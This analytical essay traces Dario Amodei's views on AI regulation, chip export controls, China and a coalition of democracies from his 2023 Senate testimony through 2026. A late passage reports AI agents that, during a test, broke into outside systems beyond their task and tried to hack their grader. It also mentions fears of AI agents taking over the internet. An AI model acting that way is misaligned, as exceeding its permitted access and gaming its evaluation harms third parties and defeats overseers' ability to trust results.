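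Amodei's third recommendation was to fund research on how to measure AI systems, because nobody yet knew how to find everything a model could do without first releasing it widely. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, oversee the work. He told Blumenthal that without good measurements, the whole regulatory system would be "a rubber stamp".

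Amodei joined the three recommendations in a short passage at the end. Better measurement makes the tests meaningful, and controlling the supply chain gives America enough "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its national lead. In full, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Strict tests may slow American developers down.
2. Foreign rivals who don't face the tests would then gain on them.
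3. The government could be reluctant to impose tests that cost the country its lead.
4. Denying the rivals chips and equipment slows them down as well.
5. The government can therefore impose the tests and keep the lead.

In July 2023, fifteen months before *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued to the Senate that a lead in AI would let one side be careful. Section 4 of the essay lacks this defence against Tegmark.

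He also wrote that because AI systems are hard to control even when developers put safety first, there was a real possibility that strict standards would cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. Ideally, he added, companies would instead compete to meet the standards first, which would speed up safety research.

Whether the breathing room is enough depends on how the tests slow developers. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead. If the tests cause a single delay of three months, it is still nine months ahead. But if they slow American progress by a quarter every year, the rival gains three months a year and catches up after four years. To preserve the lead indefinitely, the controls would have to slow the rival's progress by a quarter too. Unless the disadvantage compounds, having fewer chips mostly puts a rival a fixed number of months behind,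 so denying it chips can offset a temporary pause better than permanently slower development.

Two other gaps remain. Controls on chips don't oblige Congress to regulate anyone, so a government could use them to gain time and then let its companies spend that time developing AI faster. American tests also cover only American models, so a rival that is a year behind will still build a model that can help with biological weapons a year later, perhaps without testing it. Amodei didn't tell the senators what should happen then. He later offered an answer in the last part of the entente strategy, in which rivals accept the coalition's terms.

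### What he said when senators raised China

Senator Josh Hawley turned to the supply chain in the second half of the hearing, one of three subjects his office picked out in its summary, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He asked where most AI chips were made. Amodei named TSMC in Taiwan as an important manufacturer and said that Nvidia then turned TSMC's output into finished processors, though he admitted he didn't know exactly where.

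Hawley asked whether the United States should limit or ban components made in China. Amodei replied that he didn't have "a huge amount of knowledge" about that, and suggested thinking "in the other direction", about whether the products of America's supply chain were ending up in the wrong places. He was worried about what others could buy or steal from America, rather than what America bought from China. He then moved from chips to models, and mentioned that Anthropic had published a blog post that day about protecting models from theft.

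Hawley next asked him what a successful Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei said he wasn't an economist, but that a very large fraction of the chips passed through Taiwan, which was a "hot spot" and certainly a concern. Russell said that if the invasion happened tomorrow, "we would be in a huge amount of trouble", although he understood that there were plans to sabotage TSMC's plants before China could use them. Hawley concluded that the United States needed to decouple its supply chains from China very quickly.

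Amodei then said, without being asked, that moving chip production to the United States was "absolutely essential" and had to go faster, though he didn't comment on decoupling from China. He expected the frightening applications in two to three years, whereas new plants looked about five to seven years away. On those figures, a plant begun in 2023 would open between 2028 and 2030. American plants would be good insurance against a war over Taiwan during a long rivalry, but they could do little about the biological risks he expected by 2025 or 2026.

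Secure supplies also mattered to Anthropic. Hawley had earlier asked Amodei about Google's reported $300 million investment in the company. Amodei replied that the relationship was mainly about hardware, since training models requires chips, and that the investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing.

Blumenthal raised geopolitics most directly when he asked which countries were closest to the United States in developing AI ("Is it China?") and whether there were rogue nations to bring into an international body. Russell answered first, saying the closest competitor was probably Britain, because of its universities and DeepMind. He had visited the main Chinese institutions working on AGI a month before, and his sense was that "we've slightly overstated the level of threat that they currently present".

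Russell agreed that China intended to lead the world and was probably investing more public money than the United States. But he said its strengths were in areas such as face and voice recognition. He had been on a panel in Tianjin for the top 50 Chinese AI start-ups, and estimated that state security was the main customer of about 40 of them. In his view, the government was also ruining a fairly good academic sector by making researchers meet publication targets.

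Bengio spoke next, about allies. Blumenthal then changed the subject to safety testing, so Amodei never answered the question. His silence shouldn't be read as a refusal, since the chairman hadn't called on him, but he could have spoken up anyway, as he had about chip plants a few minutes earlier. He didn't say "China" at any point in the hearing, and the word doesn't appear in his written statement.

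Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Amodei chose testing and auditing. He added that the rules had to be in place by 2025 or 2026, perhaps even 2024, or "we're going to have a really bad time". He didn't mention the supply chain here, although he had put it first in his list of recommendations.

Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks in case senators wanted to submit written questions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists only the three statements and the published record, so it gives no sign of a later answer about China.

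### How Bengio and Russell would have avoided a race

All three witnesses wanted the government to regulate AI and had signed a public statement that AI carried a risk of human extinction. But Bengio and Russell paid much more attention to other countries than Amodei did, and neither proposed staying ahead of China as the solution.

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, recommended a network of secure laboratories in several countries to develop defences against AI systems that had escaped control or fallen into the wrong hands. The laboratories would work under "multilateral oversight", which was meant to reduce the danger of an arms race. He wanted neutral, preferably non-profit bodies to run the research, free from national and commercial interests. He also called for a worldwide treaty on AI safety and a United Nations agency like the International Atomic Energy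 Agency.

Amodei said this would work on two levels. A group of trusted allies would carry out the defensive research, some of it in secret. He suggested starting with the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) or the G7 group of large democracies. The safety rules would apply to everyone, and he said "we need to agree with China" on them.

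It was Bengio, not Amodei, who proposed a coalition of democracies in July 2023. He gave a reason that is missing from Amodei's later version. He said that a democracy might stop being one, and that it would be dangerous if that country alone had power over a superhuman AI. With several partners, the others could protect themselves if this happened to one of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that each government has a 5% chance of becoming dangerous, independently of the others. If only one country is involved, there is a 5% chance that nobody trustworthy has the technology. With five countries, that chance falls to about one in three million, but the chance that at least one of them becomes dangerous rises to 23%. Under Bengio's plan, more governments could misuse the technology, but somebody would almost certainly be able to resist them. Real democracies influence one another, so the true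 benefit would be smaller.

The plan would still face the security dilemma, because China could not easily tell whether secret laboratories run by American allies were developing defences or weapons. The witnesses did not discuss how to reassure China.

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, thought a global agreement was possible because every state has an interest in keeping AI safe and under human control. He pointed to the agreements on nuclear safety and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. His argument is close to Tegmark's later one and has the same weakness, since a state can share that interest and still cheat.

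Russell also saw the importance of the chip bottleneck. Amodei wanted to control who received the chips, but Russell suggested hardware that checks each program and refuses to run it unless it is known to be safe. At first the check might only confirm that an authorised producer had signed the program. Eventually each program would carry a mathematical proof of its safety, which the chip could verify quickly.

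If it worked, this would restrain a reckless American company as well as a foreign one, and nobody would have to decide which countries should get chips. Russell admitted that the change would be a "huge lift". Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large language model, and a government that made its own chips could leave out the checks. Amodei's approach was cruder, but governments could use it immediately and had already started to.

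The two men also disagreed about whether America needed breathing room. Russell told the senators that there was "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", because an AI system that harms people is not good AI. If he was right, strict rules would not endanger America's lead. He also thought China was well behind, which would mean America already had some breathing room. Amodei took the trade-off more seriously, and his argument depends on it.

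### The testimony and the eight claims

The testimony contains three of the eight claims that make up the entente strategy, though one of them has a different purpose.

| Claim in the 2024 essay | Amodei in July 2023 | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI will shift power between nations | Present, in one sentence of the written statement | Russell mentioned geopolitical effects, including less conflict over wealth |
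| Democracies must be ahead, to set the terms | Partly present: the United States should keep its lead, so that it can regulate its own companies | Nothing similar |
| The chip supply chain is the lever | Present, as the first recommendation | Russell wanted to use it for safety checks |
| The coalition should scale quickly | Absent; he accepted a possible slowdown | Nothing similar |
| A coalition of democracies should act together | Absent, though he noted that several governments had taken steps on supply chains | Bengio proposed allied laboratories |
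| The coalition needs military superiority | Absent | Nothing similar |
| Countries share the benefits in return for support | Absent; he described benefits without conditions | Bengio and Russell wanted wide benefits, also without conditions |
| Isolated rivals accept the coalition's terms | Absent | Bengio and Russell wanted a global agreement on safety |

Most of these absences show very little, because even a witness with a complete plan for defeating authoritarianism would have had little reason to present it at this hearing. Its title was "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation", and the subcommittee dealt with privacy, technology and the law. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office began its summary, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, with election security. Senators also asked about telephone scams, copyright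 and the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for ChatGPT.

Suppose a reader thought, before seeing the transcript, that there was a 50% chance Amodei already had the whole strategy in mind. If there was an 80% chance that he would have kept it to himself at a hearing like this, his silence should lower the reader's estimate only to about 44%.

Amodei's not mentioning a coalition is slightly stronger evidence, because Blumenthal asked about adversaries and allies, and Bengio did mention one in response. Amodei also wrote of America's lead and America's companies throughout. But he may have been tailoring his words to American senators, who can regulate only American companies.

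The difference over speed is harder to explain by the setting, because the written statement contains an opposing view. In 2024 Amodei wanted the democracies to scale quickly. In 2023 he told Congress that a substantial slowdown might be necessary, and he asked for speed only on tests and chip factories. A country could build a lead first and later use it to slow down for safety, but he didn't describe that sequence in either document. As the chief executive of an AI company, he also had an obvious reason to sound willing to slow down in front of senators who were planning to regulate it.

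## How did his statements on China change between the testimony and the essay?

Amodei never got to answer the question about China at the Senate hearing, but about a week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the country directly. Amodei returned to the subject several times before he published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, usually because an interviewer had mentioned races or superpowers. By the summer of 2024 he was describing the danger as autocracies getting ahead of democracies.

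### August 2023: ahead, but easy to rob

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked why Chinese laboratories had underperformed even though Baidu once had a group working on scaling laws. Amodei said the group had grown out of the speech work he was part of, in what was essentially an American laboratory. He had never gone to China, so his year at Baidu had taught him less about the country than one might expect.

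He thought Chinese companies had focused on commercial products and neglected basic research on scaling until ChatGPT's release acted as a "starting gun". He considered the United States "substantially ahead" but thought China was trying very hard to catch up.

When Patel then asked whether China was thinking about safety and misuse, Amodei said he didn't really know. But he worried about people who claimed that China would hold back from advanced AI because its rulers value stability. He said that might be true for a while and for consumer products, but if Chinese leaders saw AI as a source of national power, they would "at least try to do what's most effective".

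Tegmark's case against the entente, made more than a year later, depends on the opposite prediction, that the Communist Party's wish to stay in power would stop it from building AGI. Amodei argued from incentives and offered Patel no evidence about Chinese policy. His argument also applies to the American government, which wants national power too.

Patel's third question about China was whether it could build a competitive laboratory from stolen blueprints. Amodei answered, "I don't know about fast", but said the possibility concerned him and was one reason Anthropic worked so hard on security. He didn't mention chips or export controls in any of his three answers, although he had put the supply chain first in his recommendations to the Senate a week earlier.

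Amodei acknowledged that the models were poorly protected. Anthropic divided its technical secrets among small groups of employees and required two keys for access to the weights, but if a state made stealing them its top priority, he said, "They would succeed." He aimed to make attacking Anthropic cost more than training a similar model.

Chip denial makes that aim harder. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $150 million to steal. A country that can buy chips has little reason to steal it. If export controls raise the country's own training cost to $500 million, stealing the model becomes less expensive than training one, and if the country can't get enough chips at any price, it might pay almost anything to steal it. A government that tightens chip controls therefore needs its companies to improve their security at the same time. Amodei had recommended both to the Senate, but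 without explaining that chip controls increase the need for security.

### Who should control it?

Patel asked whether misuse or misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) would be the bigger problem. Amodei said that a good future required solving both, then brought up another issue himself, saying that rapid progress would also create a big problem for "the balance of power between countries". He had covered this in one sentence of his written testimony, but now he treated it as something that any workable plan would have to address.

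He was much less sure who should be in charge of powerful AI. He expected it to need "some kind of government or assembly of government bodies", but he wouldn't simply hand it to the United Nations or whoever was in office. He wanted a politically legitimate process that gave a role to the people building the technology, elected authorities and everyone it affected. He thought that if Anthropic ever had a broad role in such decisions, its governing body should include people from around the world.

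Amodei didn't say that the assembly of governments would be a coalition of democracies, and his mention of people from around the world suggests something wider. He also didn't say that one group of countries should prevail over another. He warned Patel against being "overly constructive and utopian" about untried institutions. He showed little of that caution when he hoped for an "eternal 1991" in the essay, though he hedged that hope too.

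He also repeated his willingness to slow down. He expected spending on the largest models to rise about a hundredfold, but stressed that he was predicting what the economy would do, not recommending it. He said that as the danger grew, companies or governments might decide "not to scale as fast as we could", and that Anthropic supported this and he hoped it would happen. He no longer had senators to reassure, which makes it less likely that he had told them the same thing only to please them. But he still had some reason to sound cautious, because Patel's audience includes many people who worry about AI safety.

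### Autumn 2023: a promise to pause

Anthropic soon made a formal commitment along these lines in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, the company said it would pause scaling or delay releases whenever it couldn't meet the safety procedures for the next level. For example, if it was ready to train a new model in March but its defences against theft wouldn't be ready until June, it would wait, even if its competitors went ahead.

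The policy described one emergency in which Anthropic could imagine loosening its own restrictions, in consultation with governments. A rogue state would have to be scaling so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe, and AI would have to be able to help stop it. So the company had already considered that a hostile country's progress might justify taking more risk. But this was a much stricter condition than Amodei's in 2024, when he wanted democracies to scale quickly before any emergency had arisen.

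Amodei presented the policy at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, and Anthropic published his speech as *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the published text, he began with the speed of progress, saying that the available computation was growing eightfold a year. He treated this growth as a reason for developers to keep checking the AI systems they had made, but a year later he made fast growth in computing power part of his plan for beating authoritarian rivals.

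The British government had invited China, which signed the summit's general declaration alongside the United States. A smaller group discussed safety testing the next day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including Anthropic. China wasn't among them, and nearly all the governments were democracies.

This resembles what Bengio had suggested to the Senate, which was broad agreement on principles and closer work among allies. Britain chose the guests, so the guest list isn't evidence of what Amodei wanted, but it shows that a group of mostly democratic governments was already working with AI companies a year before he proposed such a group for strategic purposes.

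Anthropic's other statements from these months were also about how developers should behave. In its *Policy recap Q4 2023*, Anthropic endorsed the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and hoped that its own scaling policy would be a prototype for regulation. *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, which Anthropic first sent as a letter on 5 October, covered nine areas, including the security of model weights. A company could support all these measures without a view on which country should lead.

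### 2024: keeping autocracies behind

In April 2024, Amodei brought up China unprompted while explaining the safety levels to Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist and podcaster. He worried that at the fourth level, a state could use AI to strengthen its offensive military capabilities enough to gain a substantial geopolitical advantage. He gave North Korea, China and Russia as examples, and thought models might reach that level between 2025 and 2028.

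Amodei's Senate testimony had focused on biological weapons. When he spoke to Klein, he also feared what hostile governments and their armed forces might do with AI, but he didn't suggest that democracies should seek military superiority.

He said more two months later in an interview in Oslo, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024). Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, asked how anyone could regulate AI once it was part of the race between the superpowers and built into their weapons. Amodei said governments could regulate AI at home much as they regulate cars and aeroplanes, which are valuable but dangerous and have to pass safety tests. But he said there was a "race to the bottom" between countries, which he called an inherently difficult problem.

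Amodei told Tangen that he didn't want anyone to build recklessly fast, particularly with weapons. But as an American visiting another democracy, he was "very worried" about what would happen if autocratic regimes led in AI. Tangen had spoken only of superpowers, so Amodei introduced the contrast between democracies and autocracies himself. The fear that autocracies would lead is the central fear behind the entente strategy in his essay, which came out three and a half months later.

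Tangen asked how far behind the autocracies were. Amodei found it hard to say, but mentioned the restrictions on sending chips and chipmaking equipment to Russia and China. He thought that if the American government handled the restrictions well, it could keep those countries perhaps two or three years behind, which didn't leave much margin.

That guess was optimistic by his own figures. If computing power grows eightfold a year, as he said at Bletchley, and algorithms double in efficiency each year, as he told the Senate, effective compute grows 16-fold a year. A rival short only of chips would then trail by two years if the leader had 256 times as many chips, and by three years if the leader had about 4,000 times as many. Even at the slowest growth rate in his testimony, the leader would need 32 times as many chips for a two-year lead and about 180 times as many for a three-year lead. Seven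 months later, he estimated that DeepSeek lagged by less than a year.

Amodei told Tangen there was a good chance that models would be better than most humans at most things by 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027. If the democracies built such models in 2026, a lead of two or three years would run out in 2028 or 2029. This explains why he thought the margin was thin, even though two years is a long time in AI.

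Rising training costs also made chip denial more practical. Amodei said a current model cost about $100 million to train, others already in training were closer to $1 billion, and training of $10 billion models might start in 2025. Chip denial was impractical in 2018 because the largest runs needed only a few million dollars' worth of hardware, but a government has some chance of noticing $10 billion worth. He could therefore have come to favor chip denial more because it was more likely to work, even if his view of China had not changed.

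But Amodei had become less eager for legislation. In July 2023 he wanted safety rules in force by 2025 or 2026. In Oslo he wondered whether it was too early for them. He preferred to let companies experiment with policies like Anthropic's until most had adopted something similar, and then use the law to compel the remaining 20% or so. The breathing room he had described to the Senate is less urgent if the government should wait for industry to work out the rules first, though companies could still use the time for voluntary safety work.

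In the same interview, he also described AI as capable as a Nobel Prize-winning scientist and imagined a million copies of such a system working on biology. He combined these two ideas in the later essay, published in October, and also considered how they would affect relations between states.

### Aschenbrenner, Altman and the Chinese releases

In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, an open-weight model so cheap to use that it started a price war in China. Alibaba released its Qwen2 models in June and Qwen2.5 in September. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays arguing that the United States must keep a healthy lead over China, partly to have time for safety. He wanted a government-led project with close democratic allies. Other countries would get a share of AI's peaceful benefits if they accepted limits on their own AI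 work, and he too cited Atoms for Peace. In July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called in the Washington Post for a US-led coalition to make sure that a democratic vision of AI prevailed over an authoritarian one. Both men published the idea of a coalition before Amodei did, and Aschenbrenner had also published much of the bargain with other countries.

Weeks before he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei discussed Aschenbrenner's essay on Econ 102, a podcast hosted by the economics writer Noah Smith and the investor Erik Torenberg. The conversation took place no earlier than 26 August 2024, because they also spoke about Elon Musk's support for SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, and Musk announced his support that day.

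Econ 102's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047* is a machine-made summary. It is a reasonable guide to Amodei's arguments but not to his wording, and it attributes to "Eric" several views that are almost certainly Amodei's. According to the summary, Amodei found Aschenbrenner's essay interesting but more favourable to nationalisation than he was. He still expected governments to become heavily involved, because it could turn out badly if a few powerful companies acted alone.

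This shows that Amodei knew the argument, but not that he got his strategy from it. The missing RAND paper is another possible source. Nothing he said in these interviews connects his strategy to Altman's article or to any particular Chinese model.

### The argument just before the essay

On Econ 102, Amodei was asked whether competition between companies or between countries was more dangerous. He compared competition between the United States and China to a new Cold War and feared that powerful AI could shift the balance towards autocracies. He supported the American chip restrictions as a way to gain time to deal with the safety risks.

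Amodei later extended the argument about breathing room from his testimony by adding that nobody could enforce rules between countries. If agreements are unreliable and autocracies are dangerous, staying ahead looks like the safer choice.

The assumption that nobody could enforce an agreement is weak. The countries that control the chip supply could enforce one by selling chips only to governments that let inspectors see how the chips are used. Amodei treated chip restrictions as a way to delay rivals. Even in the essay, where he offers rivals benefits in exchange for cooperation, he doesn't discuss selling them chips on that condition.

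He also said he was relieved that some people in China took the risks seriously. But he didn't think they had a democratic means of holding their government to account, and he said that authoritarian governments had historically been more reckless than democratic ones. An agreement would therefore depend on leaders whom these people couldn't remove. Agreements with authoritarian governments can still be useful, though, since the Soviet Union signed and largely kept several on nuclear arms control.

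Elsewhere in the conversation, Amodei expressed views that were close to the essay's but not the same. He discussed using AI to combine intelligence data and coordinate military logistics, and expected governments to see these uses as vital to national defence. He also worried that the profits from AI would go mostly to AI companies and their employees, while developing countries fell behind. He treated sharing the benefits as a matter of fairness and didn't suggest withholding them from countries that refused to support a coalition.

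| Part of the strategy missing from the 2023 testimony | Closest earlier statement | First stated outright |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | An "assembly of government bodies" to control powerful AI (August 2023) | The essay, October 2024 |
| Military superiority | Fear that hostile states would gain a military advantage (April 2024); military uses of AI (about September 2024) | The essay |
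| Benefits in return for support | Concern that poor countries would miss out (about September 2024) | The essay |
| Scaling quickly | Tension between outpacing autocracies and staying safe (about September 2024) | The essay |

The essay was the first of these statements in which Amodei recommended any of the four, but he had been moving towards some of them for months. By June 2024 he had publicly expressed his fear of autocracies leading, and a coalition of democracies is a fairly natural response to that fear. The demand for speed is a sharper change, because in August 2023 he hoped that companies or governments would hold back scaling, and in June 2024 he warned against building as fast as possible.

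By the time of the Econ 102 conversation, he was looking for a way to have both speed and safety. He thought the amended version of SB 1047 did more good than harm, and dismissed companies' threats to leave California over it as a negotiating tactic. So he didn't think competing with China required leaving American companies unregulated. Some weeks later he urged democracies to scale quickly. He didn't add that they should pause if their safety measures fell behind, which Anthropic had promised to do a year before.

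## Has his position changed since the essay?

In September 2026, less than two years after urging the democracies to scale quickly, Amodei reversed his view of speed and told them to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He supported denying China advanced chips just as firmly as before, and he asked Washington to do so and to hold as large a lead as it could. He had also come to expect much more of the democracies in his coalition.

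### From essay to requests

The 2024 essay contained very little policy detail, but Anthropic supplied some over the following year. In March 2025 it sent the White House recommendations for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national strategy for AI. Anthropic expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked the government to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China and to lower the number of chips that companies could export to most countries without a licence. It also proposed requiring countries to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting a large number of American chips.

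That last request is a small version of the entente's bargain, since it offers chips in exchange for meeting security conditions. Anthropic also asked for 50 gigawatts of new electricity for AI by 2027, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors, so it still wanted the United States to scale quickly. It also called for national security testing and better protection of models, much as Amodei had in his Senate testimony.

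In June 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He said that America could win the race to powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless it also got safety right. The dangers of American AI are an awkward subject to raise before a committee focused on China, so his testimony is better evidence of what Anthropic believed than the same words would have been at a hearing on safety.

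In September 2025, Anthropic tightened its own denial of Claude to Chinese companies. It already refused customers in China, but a Chinese company could sign up through a subsidiary elsewhere. The new terms excluded any company, wherever it was based, that was more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in a country Anthropic doesn't serve. No American law required this, and it cost Anthropic sales.

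Around the same time, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra described three contests with China: to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to use them in business and national security. He thought American hardware shouldn't power Chinese data centres, whether they helped China reach the frontier or compete with American companies abroad. In the 2024 essay, Amodei had wanted a lead in powerful AI. Chhabra also wanted to limit China's share of the world market, a broader aim that is harder to justify as self-defence.

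In December 2025, Chhabra urged senators to resist exports of H200-class chips. His appeal failed within a week, and the new licensing policy took effect on 13 January 2026. A week later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He extended the comparison the same month in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where the seller also brags that Boeing made the missile casings.

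The comparison works well against the argument he was mocking, that America wins if the world runs on its technology. If a product lets your enemy defeat you, it doesn't help that you made it. But a single chip can do almost nothing, whereas a single nuclear weapon can destroy a city, so the danger of chip sales depends on how many are sold. Amodei had written a year earlier that the export controls weren't designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips.

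Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* extended the argument for keeping hardware from rivals to cover models' answers as well. It argued that distillation undermines export controls and that the copied models are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards. By early 2026, Anthropic wanted to keep rivals from getting chips, chipmaking equipment, data centres, its own services and the outputs of American models.

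### A coalition with entry conditions

Amodei also became much more direct about China as the adversary. The 2024 essay mentioned China once and named no Chinese company. After DeepSeek's success, he said in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that a new competitor might be joining the few companies that can train leading models, and called this "a matter of concern". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he put the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power. He gave as reasons that China was second only to the United States in AI, had an autocratic government and already ran a high-tech surveillance state. He added that the Chinese people were the most likely to suffer.

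In the January essay he also explained why a balance of power wouldn't satisfy him. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse, but an automated police force wouldn't. Even if China and the democracies both had powerful AI and neither could conquer the other, each government could still repress its own population, and nobody would be able to overthrow it.

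Amodei went further than before in describing what democracies might do. He wanted to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he raised the possibility that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official who had read the 2024 essay as a plan to overthrow the government would find little here to contradict that reading. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with Amodei about export controls but thought such an aggressively adversarial framing was unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

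The fullest account of the coalition came in June 2026, from Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. To avoid being the swordsmen, democracies should form a coalition in which:

- members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries;
- they use compatible safety standards, so that companies don't face a different test in every country;
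- they spread AI's economic benefits, for example by coordinating the approval of new medicines;
- they defend one another with AI, including drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence;
- they reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it at home;
- they help one another to manage job losses.

The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit countries that were "less naturally aligned" but met its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join.

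The military part of the strategy remains, though he describes it more defensively. In 2024 he wanted democracies to have robust military superiority. In January 2026 he wrote that they might have to match and outclass autocracies militarily. In June he wrote of mutual defence, which sounds less threatening, but a coalition strong enough to "contain and outcompete" its rivals would look much the same to Beijing.

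The ending Amodei envisions has changed more. In the 2024 essay, isolated rivals gave up competing, and he hoped for an "eternal 1991". In the June essay, the coalition instead contains any regimes that refuse to join. That is more realistic about how governments behave, but it makes a short lead a bigger problem. Cold War containment lasted more than forty years, and denying chips seems to produce a lead of about a year at best. A coalition that intends to contain China for decades needs either another advantage or the compounding lead that Anthropic expects but hasn't measured.

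Amodei now proposes a better incentive for joining the coalition. Under the 2024 version, the coalition might have had to withhold medicines from sick people because of their governments' alignment. Coordinated drug approval largely avoids this, because countries outside the arrangement could still buy the medicines and test them through their own regulators, though members would get them sooner. The most valuable benefit is now access to chips, which would be much easier to justify withholding than a cure.

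It is less clear who would qualify. In January, Amodei warned that undemocratic countries with large data centres could seize them and use the AI inside for their own ends. Under the June plan, such a country could join if it rejected AI-powered repression, but he doesn't say who would check. The United States wouldn't qualify at present, because members must have safeguards like those he proposes elsewhere in the essay, and he presents several of these as changes American law still needs.

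Amodei thanked Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and RAND's then president, Jason Matheny, for comments on drafts of the June essay. Both had helped write the Hoover Institution's 2024 report. So he was in contact with them by 2026, but this doesn't help identify the missing RAND paper.

### When the democracies are the danger

In 2024 Amodei treated democracies mainly as the side that had to win. In January 2026 he placed them second on his list of dangers, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies such as his own. He compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

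His reasoning was the same as for autocracies. A democratic government that wants to turn its army or intelligence services on its own people needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal is one of the main protections citizens have. AI could reduce the number of people needed to a handful. Existing law may not help, because lawmakers assumed certain things were impossible. For example, Amodei thought it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record every conversation held in public. Until now nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out who was disloyal.

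He proposed that democracies use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applied this rule differently to different uses:

| Use of AI | His position in January 2026 | What he added in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of a country's own citizens | Entirely illegitimate | Stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk to analyse it |
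| Mass propaganda aimed at citizens | Entirely illegitimate | Nothing specific |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Legitimate for defence, but with great caution and more oversight | Ban them inside the country; make them answer to courts and legislatures |
| AI advice on strategy | Legitimate for defence, with safeguards | In legal or regulatory action, give citizens AI as capable as the government's |

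A dispute with the Pentagon tested the rule in February 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The United States, which would have to lead Amodei's coalition, had therefore refused limits close to the ones he wanted all members to accept. The dispute also shows that he meant what he wrote about surveillance, since he held to it despite serious consequences for the company.

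By June he was writing that AI might soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. This partly answers Bengio's worry in 2023 that a democracy with superhuman AI might stop being a democracy. Bengio wanted several countries to have the technology, so that if one stopped being democratic, the others could resist it. Amodei relies mostly on each country's own laws. His coalition members defend one another against outsiders, but he doesn't discuss what they should do if one of them turns on its own citizens or on the other members. If that member were the United States, the others would depend on it for most of their AI.

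### Why he decided to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei still thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw room only for "a slight moderation". He thought that denying authoritarian countries chips would delay them for a few years, and that the democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

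By September he had concluded that this wasn't enough, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be taking a test, broke into outside systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar goals could take over much of the internet.

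Neither reason concerns China. He attributed this change in strategy to specific new evidence about the behaviour of American AI systems. In a July 2026 letter that Anthropic published, he had written that he had held his positions on the main dangers "consistently for many years". That fairly describes his fear of authoritarian AI, but not his views on speed.

His plan has three steps, and companies and governments don't have to take them strictly in order.

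1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading AI company gives outside experts the kind of access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and OpenAI soon matched it.
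2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. This needs the government's help, because competitors who jointly agree to hold back their products could break competition law.
3. **Global coordination.** The democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

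According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the last step has four levels. The first is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the fourth is a full pause.

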